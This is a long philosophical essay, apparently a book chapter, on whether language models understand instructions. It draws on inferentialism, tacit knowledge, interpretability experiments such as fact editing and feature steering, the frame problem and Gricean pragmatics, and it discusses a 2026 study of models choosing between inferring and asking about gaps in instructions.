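- **Hyperinferentialism** holds that the steps from sentences to other sentences are enough.

Brandom defends the strong version and rejects hyperinferentialism. Fodor and Lepore complain that applying words to things "more or less drops out" of his theory. But they also quote his view that an expression's content lies in the step from the circumstances in which using it is right to the consequences of using it. For "red", those circumstances include having something red in front of you.

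A text-only model could satisfy hyperinferentialism if its steps from one sentence to the next count as inferences. It could also meet the one condition that weak inferentialism sets, but that wouldn't show that it understands, because weak inferentialism doesn't specify what else understanding requires. It couldn't satisfy strong inferentialism for words like "red", because it has never called something red in response to seeing it.

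The lawyer's instruction is an easier case than "red". It concerns a document, a word count, some sums of money and an email, all of which an assistant with access to files and email deals with directly. The assistant reads the contract itself rather than a description of it, and when it calls the email tool, the client receives a message. So an assistant might satisfy the strong version for "send" and "under 200 words" even if it could never do so for "red". "Checked" is harder, because the assistant can't see the lawyer do the checking and usually has to rely on the lawyer's word.

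### The dispute over language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write. Much of the sceptical case is older than the models. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese manipulates Chinese symbols by following a rule book, and could give perfect answers without understanding a word. Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only through other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

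If meaning lies in how sentences bear on one another, as inferentialists hold, then a large collection of text contains a lot of it. People who think a word gets its meaning by standing for a thing can't give this reply. Anders Søgaard has argued along these lines. According to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines do not understand* (2023), he holds that machines are capable of "inferential semantics" and can also learn what words refer to if they have input from sensors. Landgrebe and Smith object that he confuses language as people use it with the inert strings of symbols stored on a hard drive. "Inert strings of symbols" is a fair description of a training set, but it doesn't settle what a system trained on one can do.

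In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) reject the idea that a sentence's meaning is the set of conditions under which it is true. A model generates sentences without regard to those conditions, so on this view its output would have no meaning, which they find counterintuitive. They prefer Brandom's theory partly because it explains meaning through public norms rather than mental states, so one can apply it to a model without first deciding whether the model has intentions or consciousness.

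The first of these arguments won't move a sceptic, since "the output has no meaning" is exactly what Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe. The second shows at most that inferentialism doesn't exclude language models from the start. A model would still have to master the norms, and Arai and Tsugawa suggest that it acquires them partly through training on human preferences. In this training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to score replies so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

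−E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the reply a person preferred, y₂ is the other reply and r is the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E averages over many comparisons. The quantity shrinks as the scores of the preferred replies rise relative to those of the other replies. The language model then learns to write replies that score well.

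This exposes the model to human judgments about the quality of replies, including their reasoning, but the formula doesn't record why someone preferred a reply. Ranking a summary higher because it avoids a bad inference has the same effect on the score as ranking it higher because it is polite. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge tensions between their reading and the way models process language, and say their theoretical claims need more empirical work.

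Other inferentialists draw the opposite conclusion from the same theory. Sambrotta's (2026) *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* endorses that paper's argument that models conform to rules without following them. A lift that never moves with its doors open conforms to a safety rule, but nobody would say it follows the rule. When adults correct a child's use of a word, they treat the child as having made a commitment and being answerable for it. On this argument, training a model only adjusts which words tend to follow which others, and because the model never takes on the commitments that a real assertion involves, its outputs are simulations of assertions.

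This argument relies on Brandom, but it is hard to reconcile with two things he says in his 2007 lecture. Sambrotta holds that a system could be indistinguishable from a competent speaker and still not understand. Brandom sees no point in denying that something really talks if nobody can tell it from other speakers in conversation, however long and wide-ranging. He also says that training can turn one set of abilities into another in ways that nobody can specify in advance, and that only experience can show whether a given kind of training works for a given kind of creature. If so, the fact that a model is trained to predict the next word doesn't settle what it has learned. Brandom has doubts about machine understanding too, but for a different reason. He doubts that anyone could build up the ability to ignore irrelevant considerations from abilities that don't already involve language.

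In an earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, Sambrotta (2023) argues that only someone whom others can hold responsible can follow inferential rules. He says that this requires the ability to learn from mistakes, and developers do train models on corrections. He also says that a responsible speaker must be able to appreciate punishment and reward, and that machines can't because they can't suffer or enjoy anything. His conclusion depends on this second condition, but it is hard to see why understanding should require it. Someone who felt no shame or fear could presumably still work out that a later edit needs a new check.

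Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, without relying on inferentialism, that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning. Language models lack such intentions, they say, so their outputs are meaningless. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. Her intention seems to have fixed what she said. If a model produced the same sentence with no intention behind it, they argue, nothing would settle which kind of bat it was about.

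Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack intentions depends partly on a doubtful description of how models work. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only until attention adds information from the context. After that, "bat" has different numbers in a question about flying mammals than in a cricket report. Arai and Tsugawa describe models of this type as learning representations of words in context. This correction doesn't affect Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper point that any set of numbers could stand for many different things, and that the numbers alone don't determine which.

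Hattiangadi and Schoubye use that point against inferentialism. Many inferentialists hold that to mean "and" is to follow two rules: from A and B, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer each of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a model's outputs may conform to these rules. But an electrical switch that turns on a light only when two inputs are live has the same structure and doesn't mean anything. The rules are about "and" only if A and B are already meaningful.

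One argument that models don't respond to meaning uses an imagined community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If text in the two languages had the same statistics, a model would learn the same thing from either. A hyperinferentialist could reply that if every step from sentence to sentence is the same in both languages, then so are the meanings. Strong inferentialism gives a better answer, because the two communities would differ in what they do. Suppose that "send" in English* means what we mean by "delete". A model with no tools could never discover the difference, but an assistant that can act would discover it the first time an English* speaker complained that it had emailed a file they wanted deleted.

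At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They base this on observations of what it does and assumptions about how mental capacities are connected. Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) argues from within inferentialism, and Sambrotta cites it as an example of the view that a system could have conceptual understanding without being conscious.

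Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* takes a more moderate position, distinguishing between responding to norms and owning them. A system responds to a norm if it tracks the norm, adjusts to it and repairs its mistakes. It owns the norm if it treats its claims as commitments for which others can hold it to account. Leighton argues that language models already respond to norms but don't own them. In a test that fits this view, Muhammad stipulated a finding that contradicted a premise of an AI system's explanation. The system stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't cleanly withdraw what it had said. This was a single conversation, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

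In the lawyer's example, how much the assistant understands depends on how fully it responds to a norm. We can test whether an assistant refuses to share a link, waits when no one replies, and asks again after an edit, without deciding whether it has ever made a commitment. Whose commitment it is matters more once something has gone wrong. If the client relies on a sentence that nobody checked, the lawyer will have to answer for it, however well the assistant understood the rest of the instruction.

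## What a model knows without stating it

An assistant that asks for a new check after every edit behaves as if it knew a rule about checking, even if it never states the rule and no programmer wrote it. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that it shapes what someone does even if they can't put it into words. For example, most English speakers say "the prices are high" rather than "the prices is high", but many of them couldn't explain what the subject of a sentence is.

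Behaviour that fits a rule doesn't show that a system tacitly knows the rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If every cat in the pictures has pointy ears and slitted pupils, the network's behaviour fits a rule about ears and one about pupils equally well. The network merely conforms to both rules. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks up a stored copy and applies it. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. Nobody can simply read the rule off the system, but something inside the system corresponds to the rule and guides the behaviour.

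The linguist Noam Chomsky explained people's command of grammar by saying that they tacitly know its rules. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules those are, since many sets of rules fit what a speaker says. One way to find out is to see which abilities a speaker gains or loses together.

### A hundred sentences or twenty rules

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence is a name followed by a predicate, so there are 100 sentences. "a" refers to John and "F" means bald, so "aF" means that John is bald. "b" refers to Harry and "G" means happy, so "bG" means that Harry is happy.

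One speaker, the memoriser, has learned each of the hundred sentences separately, like phrases in a phrasebook. Another, the rule learner, knows twenty rules, one for each word, and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, so no test on the hundred sentences can tell them apart. The difference shows when they forget or learn something.

| Event | Memoriser | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
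| Forgets one item | Loses one sentence, such as "aF" | Loses ten, such as every sentence with "a" |
| Forgets two items | Loses two sentences | Loses 19 if the items are a name and a predicate, which share one sentence |
| Learns what "kF" means, where "k" is a new name | Gains one sentence | Gains ten |
| Finds out that "a" refers to Jim, not John | Has ten sentences to correct | Has one rule to correct |

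The pattern of loss can be very strong evidence. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten sentences out of a hundred, and all ten share a word in only 20 of them. If the memoriser forgot ten sentences at random, the chance of losing exactly the sentences that share a word would be about one in 870 billion.

However, people don't always forget at random. Suppose the memoriser keeps the sentences in a notebook with a page for each name. If the page for "a" falls out, the loss looks just like the rule learner's. But the notebook wouldn't help the memoriser with "k", so a useful second test is to see what a speaker can learn from one example.

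On Evans's definition, someone who tacitly knows these rules has a separate disposition for each word. To know tacitly that "a" refers to John is to be disposed to take any sentence containing "a" as being about John. These dispositions have to explain how the speaker acquires, loses and revises the ability to understand.

Two speakers can therefore both score 90% on the hundred sentences and still differ in what they can follow. If the ten sentences a speaker doesn't understand are scattered, they can follow most of what people say about anyone. If those ten all contain "a", they can follow everything except talk about John.

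Instructions form a similar grid, with operations such as "leave out", "list" and "translate" along one side and "prices", "names" and "dates" along the other. Suppose the lawyer's assistant fails to leave out the prices. If it has trouble leaving things out, it will probably also include names it should omit. If it has trouble recognising prices, it will also fail when asked to list them, and explaining what counts as a price may fix both problems. If it has learned each combination separately, correcting this mistake will not help it with the others.

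### One cause behind many performances

Defining tacit knowledge by dispositions alone could let the memoriser qualify. She understands all ten sentences with "a", so one could say that she too is disposed to take any sentence with "a" as being about John, even though her disposition is only ten separate memories added together. The philosopher Martin Davies (not the Davies who wrote about the beers in the bucket) avoids this problem by identifying tacit knowledge with the structure that underlies the dispositions, which requires one common cause to be at work in all the related performances.

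Budding sets out his account as three conditions and illustrates them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs have to represent something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern of meaning, a single mechanism has to produce all of them. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" should both lead to "Paris" by way of the same component.
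- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with similar meanings need a shared physical property that sends them to that mechanism. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

A network that had memorised each sentence about the tower separately would give the same answers, but it would fail the condition of causal systematicity. An experimenter can detect the difference by deliberately carrying out Evans's test of loss, changing the cause of one answer and checking whether the others change too. They will if they share that cause, but not if the network memorised each one separately.

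Martin Davies concluded that connectionist networks don't have tacit knowledge. These networks of simple connected units, the family to which today's language models belong, usually represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units. The pattern can vary with the context, so "coffee" may look different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them all, which Davies thought tacit knowledge requires.

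### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding replies that his condition on inputs is too strict for modern language models. She requires only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together in the space of number lists the model uses to represent words. Closeness can replace an identical property if it reliably leads to the same mechanism.

A model of this kind may not need the looser condition for a repeated word, because "coffee", like "bat", starts out as the same list of numbers in every phrase. The looser condition matters more for paraphrases. "The fee" and "what you pay each month" share no words, but an assistant that knows what a price is should treat them alike.

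Whether closeness leads to a common mechanism is an empirical question. Budding relies on an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who looked for where GPT-J, an early language model, stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Certain modules in the middle layers mattered most.

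Meng and colleagues then tested whether these modules work like entries in a directory, where a thing's name calls up its properties. They changed the weights of one module so that "Eiffel Tower" called up Rome instead of Paris. The change usually carried over to paraphrases, which would not be expected if the model had memorised each sentence separately, and it mostly left unrelated facts alone. Budding also describes a model that was edited to place the tower in Berlin and then generated text in which people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

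So GPT-J behaves more like the rule learner than the memoriser, at least for facts of this sort. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases and others affected unrelated facts, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes. She also cites Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the part where tracing had located the fact.

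That finding weakens the claim about where the model stores the fact. It also suggests that an edit might create a common cause instead of revealing one. If writing "Rome" into any of several layers could change all the answers, the later layers must treat the different phrasings alike, but the original "Paris" might still have come from several places. Knowing where a tower stands is also simpler than knowing what "until I have checked it" requires. The experiment makes it plausible that models have tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show that they tacitly know what that phrase requires.

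### Concepts, facts and principles

Other experiments have found several kinds of internal structure. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds, each with its own type of internal organisation.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the many ways one thing can appear. For example, Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature, meaning a direction in the model's internal activity, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in images. The feature could have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, so they checked that it was most active only when this bridge was involved.

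*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects what the model does. With the feature's activity fixed at ten times its normal maximum, Claude was asked about its physical form. It usually answers that it has none, but this time it claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive the output, but not how much it contributes to an ordinary answer, because ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation.

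A similar feature for prices would help the lawyer's assistant only if it activated in the right places. If it didn't activate on "consideration", the contract lawyer's word for what each side gives in exchange, the assistant could leave a price in. If it activated on every sum of money, the assistant might also cut the liability cap.

**State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. The edits to GPT-J concern stored facts. To study how a model tracks changes, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model predicted moves that would be legal in the altered position. The lawyer's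 assistant needs a similar ability to track whether the lawyer has checked the current version.

**Principled understanding** replaces a collection of facts with a rule that unifies them. The main evidence is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to solve new ones. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network's internal complexity usually falls at this point, as would be expected if a short rule had replaced the memorised examples.

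Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network added numbers on a kind of clock face, where the count returns to zero after the highest number. It had learned to turn the numbers into rotations around a circle and combine them. In Evans's terms, the network had changed from a memoriser into a rule learner during training. But the network was tiny and had a single arithmetic task, and a rule for clock arithmetic is much neater than anything in the lawyer's instruction.

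### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz warn that a model's sophisticated mechanisms don't replace its crude ones. It may still recite memorised passages, rely on which words often follow each other, and use shortcuts based on superficial clues. They therefore think it is more useful to ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task than whether language models understand.

A mixture of this kind can be hard to notice. A speaker of Evans's language might have rules for all ten predicates and eight of the names, and have memorised the twenty sentences about the other two people. She would understand all one hundred sentences, but if someone taught her a new predicate, she could use it for only eight of the ten people.

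Likewise, an assistant might recognise a monthly fee using a general concept of price but recognise late-payment charges only by the pound sign. It would do well on contracts that state every charge in pounds but miss "interest at 1.5% a month on overdue sums", and its earlier work would have given the lawyer no warning. Finding a feature for prices in the model wouldn't rule this out, because the model may not use that feature to recognise late-payment charges.

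### A crane that knows aerodynamics

The philosopher Jon Cogburn objects that Evans's definition is too broad. Applied beyond language, he argues, it implies that a flying crane knows aerodynamics. The bird adjusts its wings to the wind in ways that the theory describes, and some state of its nervous system presumably explains groups of related adjustments. Yet it would be odd to say that the bird knows the theory.

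Martin Davies's condition of semantic description doesn't clearly exclude the crane because, as Budding points out, Davies doesn't say what it takes for an input or output to represent something. A crane's senses plausibly register the wind, and signals to its muscles might count as representing movements.

Cogburn's own inferentialist repair ties tacit knowledge of a theory to claims that the knower can explicitly endorse and that the theory would justify. The crane endorses no claims, so it doesn't have tacit knowledge on this account. A speaker who agrees that "aF" means that John is bald can have it, because the rules for "a" and "F" justify that statement.

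Language models meet this condition much more easily than birds do, perhaps too easily. An assistant might tell the lawyer, "You haven't seen the new version of this sentence", because such remarks are common in its training data, while an unrelated mechanism determines whether it sends the email. To exclude that case, we need both Cogburn's condition and Martin Davies's, which is that the same internal state should produce both what the assistant says about the check and its decision to hold the draft.

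### Tacit knowledge and reasons

Evans didn't regard tacit knowledge as knowledge in the full sense, because it can't combine with a person's other beliefs. A client who believes that cancelling costs £500 can use this belief to plan a budget, bargain with the supplier or warn a friend. Tacit knowledge that "a" refers to John helps someone only to speak and understand the language, and is "not even potentially at the service of any other project", as Evans put it.

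Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, suggests that knowledge of a word's meaning is not an ordinary belief. If it were, it would be hard to say which desire explains why people use it to interpret sentences, or what else they would use it for if they wanted something different.

Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, thinks these questions have straightforward answers. She holds that speakers' knowledge of meaning is implicit, not tacit. People can't put implicit knowledge into words, but they can use it as a reason, together with their other beliefs and desires. They can't do either with tacit knowledge in Evans's sense.

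Her argument starts from the principle that a fact can be someone's reason for doing something only if they know it. She then argues that people speak and interpret each other for reasons, and that these reasons include facts about meaning, so speakers must know those facts. When Jane says that the dinner is ready, Sally understands her by relying on what the words mean and what they mean in combination. Opponents can accept that Sally knows what the sentence means, but they deny that she needs this knowledge to understand Jane.

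A lawyer's choice of words shows how a desire could affect the way someone uses what they know. The lawyer might write "penalty" to make a client take a clause seriously, or "charge" to keep the client calm. The lawyer would be using the same knowledge of the two words for opposite aims, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this knowledge has only one use.

Dean Pettit has questioned whether understanding requires knowledge. Brogaard (2024), in *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings*, describes Pettit's example of a visitor to Berlin who asks an elderly man what "Krankenschwester" means. He correctly answers "nurse", and the visitor then uses the word without trouble. But the man is senile and answers every question with "nurse". The visitor's belief about the word is true by luck, so she doesn't know what it means, yet she seems to understand it.

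In another of Pettit's cases, scientists convince a woman that surgery has scrambled her grasp of words such as "juice" and "mud", though they have done nothing to her brain. When Lucy asks her for a glass of juice, the woman doesn't bring one because she believes Lucy must want something else. Pettit holds that she still understands "juice" and that only her performance has suffered. If he is right, someone can understand a request and still fail to carry it out because of a false belief about their own competence.

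Waights Hickman's argument doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it concerns people who act for reasons, and philosophers dispute whether models do. But we can still ask whether a model uses something it has learned for one task or many. Agarwal's recipe model left out certain ingredients but rarely named them when asked what it would avoid, so its knowledge seems close to Evans's isolated kind. Knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location seems less isolated, since an edited location can also appear in the walking directions a model gives. A single model could well have both kinds of knowledge.

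The difference would matter to the lawyer. If the assistant uses what it knows about prices only when writing summaries, it might write a summary with no prices, wait for the lawyer's approval, and then attach the supplier's price list to the email.

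## Selecting what matters in the context

An assistant can know everything about prices without knowing which sums the lawyer wants left out. Suppose the contract also requires the client to pay a deposit. The assistant knows that a client may get a deposit back, that a penalty is due only if something goes wrong, and that a fee is due every month. These facts don't settle whether the deposit is one of "the prices", because that depends on why the lawyer wants them left out.

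| Situation | Why it matters | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The client and the supplier are still negotiating the monthly fee | The figure will soon be out of date | The monthly fee |
| The client plans to show the summary to a rival supplier | The rival could use any figure to set its own offer | Every sum, including the deposit and the liability cap |
| The client already has a price list with the fee and the deposit on it | Repeating them would waste space | The fee and the deposit, but not the cancellation penalty |

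The deciding fact might be in one email from three weeks ago, among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The assistant has to find that fact and recognise that it matters, which is contextual selection. A better understanding of what "price" implies wouldn't help, and would give the assistant more possible consequences to sort through.

### Brandom's argument about relevance

Brandom thinks the need to pick out what matters is the best reason to doubt that a program could build up language from simpler abilities. His example of building one ability from others is long division. People can learn to multiply and subtract before they know how to divide, and they can then divide by following a procedure that specifies when to do each. He doubts that a procedure could build the ability to speak in the same way, from abilities that a creature might have without speaking.

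His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Speaking requires updating. To understand "the client has paid the deposit", you have to know what difference it makes to the other things you and the speaker accept.
2. That difference depends on everything else you accept. A paid deposit might normally mean that the supplier has to start work, but not if the payment bounced. For each inference, a speaker has to tell which further facts would defeat it and which wouldn't.
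3. Language supplies an endless stream of further facts, and a speaker has to ignore nearly all of them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. Similarly, a death in Utah can give Brandom the same eye colour as the oldest inhabitant of the town of Provo.
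4. Only speakers can ignore such facts. Nobody can ignore what they couldn't attend to in the first place, and a creature without language can't attend to fridgeons.
5. So there is no reason to expect that an algorithm could assemble this skill from abilities that non-speakers have.

Brandom argues that no property is irrelevant to everything, so giving the program a list of silly properties to skip would not solve the problem. Whether the supplier's fridge was on last Tuesday doesn't matter to most contracts, but it could decide who pays if the contract is for storing vaccines. A speaker therefore has to work out which facts are relevant separately for each inference.

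AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, after work by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969. The original problem was how a program could record the effects of an action without also working out everything the action left unchanged. Brandom thinks the engineers' question of how to ignore things led to the harder question of what to ignore. A program saves no work if it has to examine every fact to decide which ones to ignore.

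Brandom says he has no "knock-down argument". In a footnote, he bases the conclusion partly on the fact that "we have no idea at all how" simpler abilities could combine to do the sorting. That statement described what was known in 2007, and a working example could overturn it.

He also accepts that creatures without language can acquire the skill by training, as every infant does. Similarly, he says, someone who draws good portraits of horses may learn to draw people, even if capturing a likeness can't be broken down into smaller skills.

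### Lions, dogs and fridgeons

Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments*, argues that animals, like speakers, have to cope with an endless range of considerations. A lioness learns that pouncing on a young animal is a good way to get food, but not when the animal is an elephant calf with its parents nearby. A pet dog can learn that it isn't allowed on the bed, that nobody will punish it while its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means the owner is back. Schaefer reasons that animals can combine the things they do and notice in indefinitely many ways, and any of these combinations might matter to what they do next.

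Animals also ignore most of what they could attend to. A lioness stalking a zebra doesn't consider whether to spin around three times first, but she would if a circus captured her and made her spin for food. Schaefer compares her to people who never think about fridgeons until a philosophy class requires it. If animals can ignore things in this way, the skill can be one of the simpler abilities from which a program builds up language.

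The comparison works better for spinning than for fridgeons. No circus could train a lioness to respond to the eye colour of Provo's oldest inhabitant, so Brandom could insist that the range of features she can respond to, however large, leaves out everything that only language can describe. Schaefer calls the two cases closely analogous, but he doesn't show that a skill developed for one range would extend to the other. He does make it much less plausible that language created the need to ignore things.

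Schaefer also questions whether speakers need a special skill for ignoring irrelevant facts. Most of the time they don't attend to such facts, because their surroundings, habits and interests direct their attention elsewhere. He suspects that philosophers expect more of speakers because speakers owe each other reasons for what they believe. He admits that this doesn't explain why people attend to the things they do.

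The difference between ignoring something and never considering it would matter if the lawyer found the deposit in the summary. An assistant that had decided the deposit wasn't a price could explain why, and the lawyer could correct its reasoning. But if the assistant had never considered the deposit, any explanation it gave would be made up.

### Two colleagues in a bar

Brandom's examples are deliberately odd, but ordinary situations cause the same trouble. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, try to write rules for whether Alan should suggest a beer to his colleague Beto in a bar after work. Colleagues may invite each other for a beer, but someone who is going back to work shouldn't drink, and Alan shouldn't offer Beto a beer if Beto used to be an alcoholic. But the remaining work might be easy, or Beto might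 say he is happy to drink water while Alan has a beer. Each new detail needs another rule, and the list has no obvious end.

One response in early AI was to write a separate script for each kind of situation, containing only the facts and rules that usually matter there. But then the program has to choose the right script. Perini-Santos and Barth imagine friends taking someone out for a birthday dinner at a restaurant that has run out of shrimp stew. The friends should probably go elsewhere if their present is the person's favourite dish, but they can stay if their present is paying the bill. A program that compared every possible description of the evening before choosing a script would have to work through the same endless list that scripts were supposed to avoid.

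Neural networks don't need anyone to write the rules, and Perini-Santos and Barth think the way these networks learn resembles the training Brandom describes. A network can pick up huge numbers of weak regularities, such as one feature making another 1.3% more likely, so it can handle more variations of the bar scene than a programmer could list.

They nevertheless deny that networks solve the frame problem. In their view, it reappears as the problem of routing, or determining which information should reach which parts of the network and when. They cite a 2019 finding that some image-recognition networks rely more on the texture of an elephant's skin than on its shape. Such a network may miss an elephant when poor light leaves only its outline visible. Developers can make it give more weight to shape, but that fixes one case without solving the general problem.

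This evidence comes from image classifiers, and it shows that some networks misjudge what matters without ruling out that others could judge it well. A language model's attention is at least the right kind of mechanism for routing information, although it can still give weight to the wrong tokens. Perini-Santos and Barth add that existing models, including OpenAI's GPT series, tend to stick to specific domains. That claim is hard to reconcile with assistants that both summarise contracts and write software.

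### Does a trained network refute the argument?

A trained language model runs a fixed procedure made up of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. A pocket calculator can add and multiply but can't speak. If a model has the skill of picking out what matters, then an algorithm assembles that skill from abilities that non-speakers have, and the conclusion of Brandom's argument would be false. This would hold even though the model learned by training, which Brandom allows for, because the result is still an algorithm, however the developers found it.

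Brandom could reply that this isn't what he means by assembling an ability. We can say in advance how multiplying and subtracting combine in long division, but nobody could have done that for a language model, whose procedure depends on billions of numbers set in training. Perini-Santos and Barth make the related point that the same training method produces different abilities when run on different data, so the trained abilities can't simply be a rearrangement of the ones the method started with.

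This reply defends Brandom's interest in explanation. He wants to know whether we can explain speech in terms of simpler abilities, and we can't learn that from a model nobody can explain. But the reply doesn't support the claim that there is no reason to expect such an algorithm, because a working model would be a very good reason to expect one.

Models learn what is relevant from text whose writers had already decided what was worth mentioning. A sceptic might count this against them, but children learn from other speakers too, so borrowing the skill doesn't disqualify it. The danger is that a borrowed habit suits only the usual case. Most clients want to know about the deposit, so an assistant might include it in a contract summary even when a rival supplier is going to read the summary.

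Whether the argument survives therefore depends on how well models select what matters, which is something researchers can test.

### From words to what the speaker means

Philosophers of language have studied a narrower version of the problem: how a hearer gets from a speaker's words to what the speaker means. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Paul Grice argued that hearers assume speakers are cooperative, which means they say enough, say what they believe, keep to the point and speak clearly. Suppose the lawyer asks whether the summary is ready and the assistant replies, "I've read the first two pages." The lawyer will conclude that it isn't ready, because a cooperative speaker with a finished summary would have said so. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

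A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The assistant could add, "and the other pages are blank, so the summary is ready," but not "and I haven't read the first page," which contradicts the literal meaning of its words.

In Grice's account, context mostly adds implications to what a speaker literally says. It contributes to the literal content only in limited ways, such as settling whom "he" refers to. Later philosophers and linguists known as contextualists, including François Recanati, think it contributes much more. When Chet says that every beer is in the bucket, context seems to limit his literal claim to the beers at the party, so he isn't making an absurd claim about every beer in the world and merely implying a sensible one. "The prices" seems to work the same way, so an assistant that selects the wrong sums has misunderstood what the lawyer said, not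 just what the lawyer implied.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed an account of how hearers know when to stop searching. An interpretation is more relevant the more it tells the hearer and the less effort it takes. Hearers try the easiest interpretations first and stop at one that is relevant enough. This would explain why hearers never consider fridgeons. But the account works only if good interpretations come to mind early, and that is much of what Brandom wanted explained.

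### A speaker who implies and a speaker who doesn't

A gap in an instruction can mean different things depending on who wrote it. One lawyer at the firm might write "do the same for the other contract" and expect the assistant to apply the same word limit, while a colleague who writes this may have forgotten that the other contract needs a longer summary. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn such a difference between two speakers.

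The models built structures from coloured blocks on a grid by giving the coordinates and colour of each block. The instructions came from two characters, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gave 20 instructions, of which 8 were complete and 12 left out either a colour or a number of blocks. For example, an instruction might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then two more to the left of it, without naming their colour. Most people assume that the new blocks are blue too. Such assumptions were always right for Pia but right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, so a model could rely on Lisa's literal words but not on what they seemed to imply. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

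In one experiment the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In another they could ask one question per instruction instead of guessing. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 10 and a question cost 5. If *p* is the probability that the default is right, using it earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

points. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so relying on the default is better only if *p* is above 0.75. It is 1 with Pia and about 0.33 with Lisa. The best strategy is never to ask Pia anything and to ask Lisa about every gap.

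| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the default with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Used the default with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Fall in confidence with Lisa when there was a gap | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Average questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Average questions to Lisa | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were possible | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

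All three models got more than 95% of the complete instructions right, with high confidence whichever speaker gave them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini became noticeably less confident about the gaps in Lisa's instructions but not about her complete instructions, so they treated what she said differently from what she implied. Claude hardly distinguished between the speakers. Gemini's lower confidence carried over from Lisa to Pia, which rarely happened with people.

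None of the models came close to the best strategy when they could ask. Gemini lost almost 60 points by asking Pia about nearly every gap, when it could have inferred the information. It should have learned this from her answers, which always matched the default. GPT-5.1 asked Lisa nothing, although using the default with her loses about 3 points per gap on average and asking gains 5. A builder that always used the default and made no other mistakes would have got 80% of the structures right, so GPT-5.1 must have made other errors too.

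In the confidence experiment, Bila and colleagues classified the answers that departed from the default. Some were building errors, such as misplaced blocks, and others were guesses. Claude's guesses mainly varied the height of a stack, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini varied both height and colour. The models could identify what was missing when they were allowed to ask, since 164 of their 168 questions were about the missing colour or number.

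When asked at the end to compare the speakers, the models also answered incorrectly that Lisa left out more information. Both speakers had left out information equally often, and the useful difference was that only Pia's gaps were safe to fill in.

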